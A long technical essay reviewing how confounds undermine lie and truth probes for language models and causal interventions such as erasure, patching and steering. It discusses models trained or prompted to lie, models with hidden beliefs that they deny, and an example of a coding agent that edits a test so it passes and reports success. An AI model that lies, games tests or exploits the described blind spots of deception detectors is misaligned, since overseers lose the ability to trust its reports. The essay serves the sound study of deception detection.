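Meeting this minimum does not guarantee a precise estimate, and the minimum can mislead if the researcher uses the wrong rate. In one of Jayabahu's models, the labels agreed in 98.5% of cases overall, but the model lied every time it was told to. No number of answers would have made it possible to compare lies with truths under that instruction.

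Small errors in the labels are most harmful in this case. Suppose "told to lie" and "lied" always coincide, but a judge mislabels 1% of the answers. Ten of every 1,000 answers will then seem to separate the two, but only because they were mislabeled.

### A game with an ally and a rival

Aliasing can also arise in a truth probe. Researchers may fit such a probe where a model answers honestly and apply it where the model lies. Jayabahu built a game to show that a below-chance score in the second setting does not imply that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

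In each round, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code that changes every round, such as L for 0 and K for 1. If the secret value is 1, the labels are:

| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
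|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that the rules call for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter that expresses this answer | K | L |

With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on ally rounds to predict either one produces the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true value is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

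Jayabahu trained some models to play by rewarding them for the right kind of answer, and instructed others to lie to rivals. The table gives the AUROC for the true value at the last layer, measured only on rival rounds.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe fitted on ally rounds | Probe fitted on both kinds of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
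| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so information about the true value is clearly present. The probe responds to different things at different layers. In one run of the reward-trained Gemma, the probe fitted on ally rounds ranked rival rounds correctly in middle layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The middle layers probably carry the value itself, and the late layers the answer the model is about to give. Because this model never broke the rules, we cannot tell from the data whether the late layers carry the prescribed answer or the model's own.

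The last two models in the table had learned to give every rival the same answer, which is a lie about half the time, and their probes did not reverse. The labels were aliased in all five models, so aliasing alone does not determine what a probe measures.

Fitting the probe on both ally and rival rounds adds training examples in which the true value and the prescribed answer disagree. The true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern. The new probe must therefore use something else in the activations, rather than just reversing the old probe's sign. It also had about 700 training examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two probes with equal amounts of training data, but more ally rounds could not have separated the true value from the prescribed answer.

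The probe may only be reading a copy of the value from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value, for example from the numbers of items in two queues and a rule for comparing them. In one model, a probe fitted on both kinds of round was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a value stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence that the probe was not just reading a copy. However, no model lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

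### One frozen probe or a new one for each condition

Researchers who compare prompts or stages of training often refit the probe each time. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to lie to rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally rounds under each of 14 wordings. The AUROC on rival rounds ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth. When he instead fitted one probe under a fifteenth wording and scored it, unchanged, under the other 14, its AUROC ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

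Under one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the same rival rounds the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The usual check on held-out data cannot detect this disagreement, because the held-out ally rounds have the same aliasing as the training rounds.

Freezing a probe is also risky because a direction that works in one task may not work in another. Probes fitted to the stated value and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the value out, although refitted probes reached 1.000 there. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores. His results come from one game with single-letter answers, and he did not keep the exact test counts needed for confidence intervals on the main comparison.

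### How often "told to lie" agrees with "lied"

Many lie probes learn from pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. Suppose a researcher uses each instruction equally often. Under the honest instruction, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree whenever the model does not lie, and under the deceptive one they agree whenever it does. Jayabahu's formula for their agreement is the average of these two rates:

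agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the rate of lying under each instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to lie, the agreement is ½(0.95 + 0.90) = 92.5%. In 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | 475 | 50 |
| Lie | 25 | 450 |

A probe that detects only the instruction classifies 92.5% of these answers correctly and has an AUROC of 0.93 for lying, so it looks like a good lie detector. But within each column its AUROC is 0.5. A researcher could find this out by comparing the probe's scores on the 450 lies and the 50 truths in the right-hand column, although with so few truths the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.04.

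The formula uses only two rates, which any study of this kind could report without a probe or activations. Jayabahu found 100% agreement for Gemma and Qwen under his default instruction. Agreement was 78% for Llama, which lied in 12% of cases under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one. Agreement also depends on how the instruction is worded. When it only hinted that Gemma might withhold the value, Gemma lied in just 4% of cases and agreement was 52%.

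Some training sets for lie detectors contain no lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used deception probe in 2025 on true facts placed after honest and dishonest instructions, as if the model had written them. Jayabahu copied this procedure in his game, using inserted replies that never mentioned the secret value. His probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test rounds also appeared in training under other wordings, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the rounds and the wordings were new. So a high score on such data is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

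He also tested instruction probes on the model's own answers, comparing lies with truths under the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and truths to compare, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. This is too little data to determine what the probes detect, but it gives no sign that they detect lies consistently.

### Role-play as a test of lie probes

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for this problem in published probes. They wrote 1,486 factual questions, along with prompts for 15 personas who would get them wrong, such as a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered each question once as one of these personas and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. They then tested eight earlier probes on these responses, plus a version of one of the probes adapted to chat.

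In the original responses, every falsehood follows a persona prompt and every truth follows "You are a helpful assistant", so the prompt alone predicts the label. To separate the prompt from the label, the researchers inserted both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. As a check, they also inserted both after the assistant prompt. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

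| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Both after persona prompt | Both after assistant prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Stories with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
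| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe ranks the same answers almost perfectly after the assistant prompt and mostly backwards after the persona prompt. A probe that detects truth should rank them similarly after both prompts. The ranking would reverse if the probe detected whether an answer suits its prompt, because the true answer suits an assistant and the false one suits a flat-earther.

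In the first three rows, the instruction or the story also predicted the label during training. In the next two it did not, and those probes lost almost nothing under the persona prompt. But on Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on true and false statements fell from 0.672 to 0.215.

The three confounders that von Klinski and colleagues suspected are properties that usually accompany truth, and each of their tests reverses one:

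- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable. In the test, the model sees a quiz that rewards wrong answers, until a wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

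On Llama, some earlier probes passed the tests of likelihood and persona belief, but all except one scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked the original persona responses mostly backwards (0.196), so it is no better as a lie detector. Compliance results varied more on the Gemma models, where a few earlier probes scored above 0.95.

These tests keep the confound and the property perfectly aliased but reverse the relation between them. Let H be 1 for a true answer and K be 1 for a compliant one, and let a probe's score for truth be H + αK. In the compliance test K = 1 − H, so the score is α + (1 − α)H. The AUROC is 1 if α is below 1 and 0 if it is above 1. An AUROC near 0 is therefore good evidence that compliance outweighs truth in the probe, but an AUROC of 1 shows only that truth outweighs compliance. A probe with α = 0.9 would pass even though it weights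 compliance almost as heavily as truth.

The new probe differs from the one trained on true and false statements mainly in that its training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The researchers insert both answers and label them by correctness, so the answer labelled correct disobeys the instruction and is unlikely. They point out that it is unsurprising that the probe passes tests of the properties they had removed. Its results on the personas are better evidence, because the personas were not in its training data. It averaged at least 0.900 on them for all three models, but it scored lower on some fictional characters, such as 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B.

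Even this probe has a confound. The researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so the model's beliefs match the truth on every question. The results therefore cannot show whether the probe detects what the model believes, which is what lying depends on, or what is true.

### The label "lie" is also a proxy

Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so researchers infer them from what it says or does elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. Because the instruction is part of the definition, no reply can count as a lie if the model was told to be honest. The paper reduces the problem by hiding the system prompt from its probes and by testing them on other kinds of lie, including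 some that a model tells to prevent harm.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways such labels go wrong. It focuses mainly on strategic deception, the attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

A model can give a false answer without lying. The answer may be a reflex. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may have learned only a response to a name. The answer may also be fiction. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the scene like a story, describing its own posture and gaze. Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard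 to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini now believes that it is Qwen, it is not lying when it says so.

Errors in measuring a confounder leave some confounding behind, but errors in the target label can be worse, because they can make a confounded probe score higher than a correct one. Suppose a model gives 500 false answers after being told to lie, but in 100 of them the instruction has changed the model's belief, so those answers are not lies. The model gives another 500 honest, true answers without the instruction. If the researcher labels all 500 false answers as lies, a probe that detects only the instruction has a balanced accuracy of 100%, while a perfect lie detector, which flags only the 400 real lies, has 90%.

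In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They then trained 13 models with hidden beliefs. One believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that this belief appears in the model's written reasoning and affects other tasks, such as whether a French translation uses feminine forms.

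The table compares three detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on these trained models, as median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from badly placed thresholds. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell only to 0.75 for the first two detectors and to 0.62 for the third. Training the lie into the model also explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues only prompted a model to hide its belief about gender, the first and third detectors were already near chance. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so that probe's drop seems to come from the training.

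A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only the responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, so in their data, lying and writing down the hidden belief almost always occur together. This favours any detector that reads the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a more general circularity, which is that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified lie is therefore one that somebody could already detect in some way.

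### What data would separate them

To separate lying from the instruction to lie, researchers need the missing combinations, such as cases where the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. An instruction that the model obeys about half the time would provide both lies and truths under identical wording. Jayabahu's hint came close with Qwen, which lied in 55% of cases. Researchers would still have to check why the model obeyed only some of the time, since difficult questions, for instance, could produce more errors that look like lies.

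To fill the opposite cell, researchers need lies told without an instruction to lie. Some come from the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, and others from situations that give a model a reason to lie. Researchers can easily fill every cell by inserting true and false answers after the same prompt, but the model did not choose those answers, so the comparison is more about false statements than lies.

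Separating belief from truth requires questions that the model answers sincerely but wrongly, because a truth probe should flag those answers while a lie probe should not. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded these questions. To study what a model believes, Smith and colleagues suggest using models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that a test passed but has just edited the test to make it pass, the edit is evidence about what it believed. Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations.

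### When a confounded probe is still useful

A probe can be useful without detecting lying itself. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will help auditors alongside other tools, from a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. A detector of general misbehaviour may be enough for the weak hope. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing specific behaviours of current models for a detector to catch, even if these are not strategic deception.

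This reply is sound as long as the correlation holds where people use the probe. In the example with lying rates of 5% and 90%, a probe for the instruction flags 450 of the 475 lies and only 50 of the 525 truths. A company worried that customers will instruct its model to deceive people could use this probe. But if the model lies for reasons of its own, without any instruction, the probe flags nothing. The most dangerous lies would probably be uninstructed, and the results on trained models suggest that existing probes lose much of their accuracy on such lies. An AUROC of 0.75 may still help an auditor decide which transcripts to read.

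The strong hope is much further from being realized. On one of the most capable open models, the best probe or classifier reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on prompted lies. To check whether the correlation still holds in a new setting, developers need labelled lies from that setting. Jayabahu notes that they may not have any if nobody has yet caught their model lying.

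## Does acting on the activations directly avoid the problem?

Researchers who lack suitable data can instead change a model's activations and observe its output. In a probing study, the questions and instructions that produce the lies also shape the activations. When a researcher sets an activation, the prompt does not determine its new value, so a change in the output must be an effect of the intervention. Belinkov presents interventions as a way to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode.

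But an intervention can change several things at once. Suppose a researcher adds u + 0.8v, the mixed direction from the first lie-probe example, to the activations of an honest model, and the model starts to lie. She has changed the activations along both the lying direction and the length direction, and either change could be why the model lies. She no longer has to rule out other causes of the activations, but she still has to ask whether she changed only what she meant to. The answer depends on whether she erases a property, copies activations from another prompt (patching) or adds a direction (steering).

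### What linear erasure guarantees

If erasing a property from a model's activations changes the model's behavior, a researcher may conclude that the model used the property. An early method of concept erasure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats this with new classifiers until none can predict the property. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name that needs only one step, and proves when linear classifiers cannot predict a property.

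Let Z be the property, coded 0 or 1, and p the share of ones. The covariance between the activations A and the label is

Cov(A, Z) = p(1 − p) · (average of A when Z = 1 − average of A when Z = 0)

It is zero exactly when both groups have the same average activation. In that case, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. The proof has two steps:

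1. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation equalled its group's average.
2. Both groups have the same average, so the classifier would then give every item the same output, which amounts to a constant guess.

LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that brings the covariance to zero. For a single two-valued property, its formula reduces to

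r(a) = a − Cov(A, Z) · ẑ(a) / Var(ẑ)

where ẑ(a) is the best linear prediction of Z from the activation a, minus its average. This resembles residualisation, but it subtracts according to the predicted label, so it also works on new activations without labels.

The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear classifier for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

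Language models may encode properties differently, but their later layers are also nonlinear and might recover information that a linear classifier cannot. The model may therefore still be using the property even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

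### Erasing length can change lying

Erasure can also affect other properties that correlate with the erased one. If the researcher uses LEACE to erase length in the first lie-probe example, the covariance between activations and length is 0.2u + 0.25v, where u is again the direction for lying and v the direction for length. The activations predict length perfectly, so the formula becomes

r(a) = a − (0.8u + v)(N − 0.5)

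The v term gives every answer the same length coordinate, as intended. The 0.8u term also changes the coordinate for lying:

| Answer | Number | Lying coordinate before | Lying coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lie | 450 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Short lie | 50 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Long truth | 50 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Short truth | 450 | 0 | 0.4 |

Long and short answers now both average 0.5, as guaranteed. But erasing length has moved the lying coordinate of every answer by 0.4. If the model's output depended only on that coordinate, erasing length would still change the output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses length. Length is also still easy to detect among the lies alone or the truths alone, because the long answers in each class are now 0.8 lower than the short ones.

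He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. If the erased property is associated with the target, and the activations keep any linear signal for the target, then a linear classifier can still detect the erased property overall or within at least one class of the target.

They demonstrate this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the property to erase. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube's presence from the activations lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lung remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use. Among images with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.606.

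As a remedy, He and colleagues compare images with the same diagnosis and erase only the differences between those with and without a tube. This raised the linear AUROC for a collapsed lung to 0.865. The strongest classifier they tried still detected the tube about as well as it did after LEACE (0.767 compared with 0.771). In the toy example, their method would leave the lying coordinate unchanged. However, it requires labels for both properties and examples of all four combinations, so it cannot help when the two properties are perfectly aliased.

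### Completeness and selectivity

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase a property from a language model, then measured how much worse the model predicted words, a method they called amnesic probing. Belinkov reports that they found a property can be easy to decode even when removing it makes little difference to the predictions.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, a model that fills in missing words. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech depended on the method. According to the paper, INLP's result is hard to attribute to parts of speech because INLP removed so much else.

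*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both sides of this problem: completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.) The study uses sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property is whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property is the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

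The scores come from separate validation probes trained on data in which the two properties are independent. If an intervention is meant to reverse the target property, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the opposite value. If it is meant to remove the target, completeness is 1 when the probe gives both values a probability of 0.5, and 0 when it is certain of either. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's prediction for the other property, as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if that prediction moves from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78.

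The table gives the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave the best harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the property, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the property, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
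| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method achieved both goals, and every method became less selective beyond a certain strength. Nonlinear methods had the highest harmonic mean in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12.

INLP and RLACE may score low on completeness partly because of how it is measured. Canby and colleagues point out that every English subject in their task is either singular or plural, so no sentence naturally produces an activation without grammatical number. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, and their predictions for them may be unreliable. Selectivity is also measured on only one other property, so even a perfect score would not rule out changes in tense or topic.

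The effect on behaviour cannot replace these measurements. AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy on the task from 98.6% to almost zero. FGSM and the other nonlinear methods could lower it nearly as far, but only at strengths beyond their best setting, where they were much less selective. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns, it is then difficult to tell whether the behaviour changed because of the target property or because the intervention also altered other properties.

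*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, and a better balance of the two scores than AlterRep, FGSM and a related method in nearly every set of tests. Feder and colleagues instead train one classifier to remove the target property from the activations and a second to preserve other chosen properties. According to Belinkov, this differs from ordinary probing because it keeps updating the model. The result therefore describes a modified model, and only the properties the researcher chose to preserve have any protection.

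### Patching copies every difference between two prompts

Activation patching uses an activation from a real input. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores a component's activation, then runs the model on a second prompt, replacing that component's activation with the stored one. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe patching an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts.

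That need not be the city, because the prompts also differ in country, local language and type of building, and patching transfers whatever the component represents about any of these. Similarly, patching between a prompt that asks for a lie and one that asks for the truth can transfer information about the instruction, the tone and the length of the prompt. A researcher can narrow this down by varying these properties separately, as in a factorial design. If the component represents the city, patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" should leave the answer the same, since only the type of building changes, while patching between two towers in different cities should change it.

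A more precise method, subspace patching, copies only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov and colleagues found that this can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which patching succeeds through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen:

- The first coordinate is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but later layers ignore it.
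- The second is 0 for every normal prompt, but later layers would answer "Paris" if it were 1.

Suppose the researcher searches for a direction along which patching changes the answer and finds d = (1, 1)/√2. The Paris activation is (1, 0) and the Rome activation is (−1, 0), so they differ by √2 along d. Patching adds √2 · d = (1, 1) to the Rome activation, which becomes (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris".

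The direction d separates the prompts through one coordinate, which has no effect on the answer, and controls the answer through the other, which does not normally vary. So d only seems to represent the city. Patching both coordinates gives (1, 0) and the answer stays "Rome", so comparing subspace patching with full patching would expose this illusion.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues questioned how common it is in practice. The paper also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

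### Steering when two directions overlap

A steering vector calculated from confounded data adds the confound along with the target. The problem gets worse if the target and confound directions overlap. For example, let these directions be the unit vectors t = (1, 0) for the target and c = (0.6, 0.8) for the confound, which have a cosine of 0.6. Assume that later layers read each property as the activation's component along its direction.

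| Vector added | Change in target | Change in confound |
|---|---|---|
| t, the target direction | +1 | +0.6 |
| t + 0.8c, the difference of means from the confounded lie data | +1.48 | +1.40 |
| t − 0.6c, the target direction with the confound projected out | +0.64 | 0 |

Steering with even a perfect estimate of the target direction, t, changes the confound by 0.6 for every unit of change in the target. Steering with the vector from the confounded data changes it by 0.95. Projecting the confound direction out of t prevents the change in the confound but removes 36% of the effect on the target. Multiplying the projected vector by 1.56 restores that effect and gives (1, −0.75), which is 25% longer than t. In general, if the cosine between the target and confound directions is ρ, steering with t changes the confound by ρ per unit of change in the target, and projecting out the confound removes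 a share ρ² of the effect on the target, or 81% at a cosine of 0.9.

These figures depend on how later layers read the activations. A layer that read the target along (1, −0.75) would ignore the confound direction, so projecting out the confound would not change its reading of the target. A layer that read the confound along (0, 1.25) would not respond to t. The cosine therefore indicates that steering may affect the confound, but whether it does depends on the rest of the model.

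Steering can also remove a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the steering vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, where the activations have zero mean and their dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance. This kind of steering therefore has the same limits as linear erasure, including the effect on correlated properties.

### What random directions can rule out

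A common control is to repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same length, or a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If only the chosen direction or subspace changes the output, a disturbance of that size is not enough to explain the effect.

But adding a random direction usually changes the confound very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so adding one unit of it changes the confound in the steering example by about 0.016. A more useful control would change the confound as much as steering does without changing the target. Adding (0, 0.75) does this, because it changes the confound by 0.6 and the target by 0. If this vector affects the output as much as t does, the original result is no evidence that the target matters.

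*LEACE* used random subspaces as a control when erasing part-of-speech information before every layer of several language models. The table gives the number of bits each model needed per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method, and the last column is for a model that predicts text using only how common each token is.

| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
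|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have overstated the effect because it damages more of the other information. Removing a few random dimensions does almost no harm. But 17 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.4% of the variance, and the dimensions that carry parts of speech probably contain much more, including information about the words themselves.

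LEACE may also overstate the effect. After erasure, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that ignores context. Losing information about parts of speech cannot explain this by itself, because even losing all information from the context need not raise the loss above 2.66 bits. The erasure probably also produced activations that later layers processed incorrectly.

### Activations outside their usual range

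*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. The difference is harmless if, for example, it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. It is a problem if the new activation triggers a mechanism that normal inputs never trigger, as in the dormant pathway example.

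*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for this during patching. It records each component's activations on normal inputs, estimates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculates how far a patched activation a lies from the mean:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags activations with D above 2 and treats them as a likely problem if the patch also has a sizeable effect. However, D usually increases with the number of dimensions. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical one has a D of about 10, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. A researcher could instead compute D for normal activations that she did not use to estimate μ and Σ, and set the threshold from those values.

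This measure can also miss an unnatural activation. Suppose one coordinate is always 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, with both equally common. Erasing grammatical number sets the coordinate to 0, a value no sentence produces. But 0 is also the mean, so D is 0 and the activation appears typical. The measure is therefore least informative for the kind of activation that Canby and colleagues worried about.

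Some methods try to keep activations realistic. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes one that replaces activations only with others from real inputs, and another that uses a generative model to move steered activations back towards the natural range. A realistic activation can still carry the confound, because the confound is common in natural data.

### Changing one word and keeping the next 199

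*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied why the first token of a model's reasoning predicts its length. In three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was much longer on average than reasoning that began with "First" or "To". Question difficulty could have influenced both the first token and the length, so the researchers made the models answer the same questions with each opening, and the difference in length remained.

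The opening might still matter only because it changes the text right after it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing reasoning, replaced its first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of further tokens of reasoning on GSM8K. The unchanged columns average over both openings of each type.

| Model | Long opening unchanged | Changed to "First" | Short opening unchanged | Changed to "Okay" |
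|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen 7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama 8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

The text between the first token and the continuation was identical, so it cannot explain the difference. Any disruption from the mismatch between the new opening and the old text would not by itself explain why length moved towards what was typical of whichever opening the researchers inserted. Accuracy also fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points when they replaced a long opening with a short one. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where short openings reduced the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

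Liu and colleagues then looked for the places where the first token still matters. At each position, they compared the model's next-token predictions when the text began with "First" and when it began with "Okay", with the rest of the text unchanged. The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they blocked attention to the first token at these positions, the gap in output length between the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%. As a control, they blocked attention to it at every third position, which reduced the gap less even though it affected more positions.

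This control shows that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of blocked positions. But the model's next-token predictions may be uncertain at the sensitive positions, so that any disturbance there has a large effect on length. A closer control would block attention to another early token at the same positions, or to the first token at positions where the predictions are equally uncertain but the opening makes little difference.

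Keeping the text fixed also does not keep the activations fixed. When the first token changes, the model recalculates the activations for the following 199 tokens, and these can carry the first token's influence to later positions that cannot attend to it directly. That may be why some of the gap remained after blocking. The experiments give good evidence that the opening affects length in these models other than through the wording that follows it. They do not establish that the models represent a planned length, because "Okay" and "Alright" also share a conversational style that "First" and "To" lack.

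## How much residual confounding would it take to overturn a result?

A researcher who cannot remove a confounder completely can still calculate how strong the remaining confounding would have to be to explain her result. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Lin, Peña and Daoud (2023), in *Navigating Unmeasured Confounding in Quantitative Sociology*, describe it as shifting the focus from eliminating confounding to assessing how much it could affect the conclusions. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, but researchers have been slow to adopt it. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of 64 papers from leading political science journals that drew causal conclusions without a randomised experiment.

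### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the researcher regresses a probe's score on the lie label and on answer length, but has not measured how much detail each answer contains. Leaving detail out of the regression shifts the label's coefficient by

bias = impact × imbalance

The impact is how much one more unit of detail changes the score among answers with the same label and length. The imbalance is how much more detail lies contain than truths of the same length. If lies contain 0.5 more details per sentence, and each additional detail per sentence raises the score by 0.4, the coefficient is too high by 0.2.

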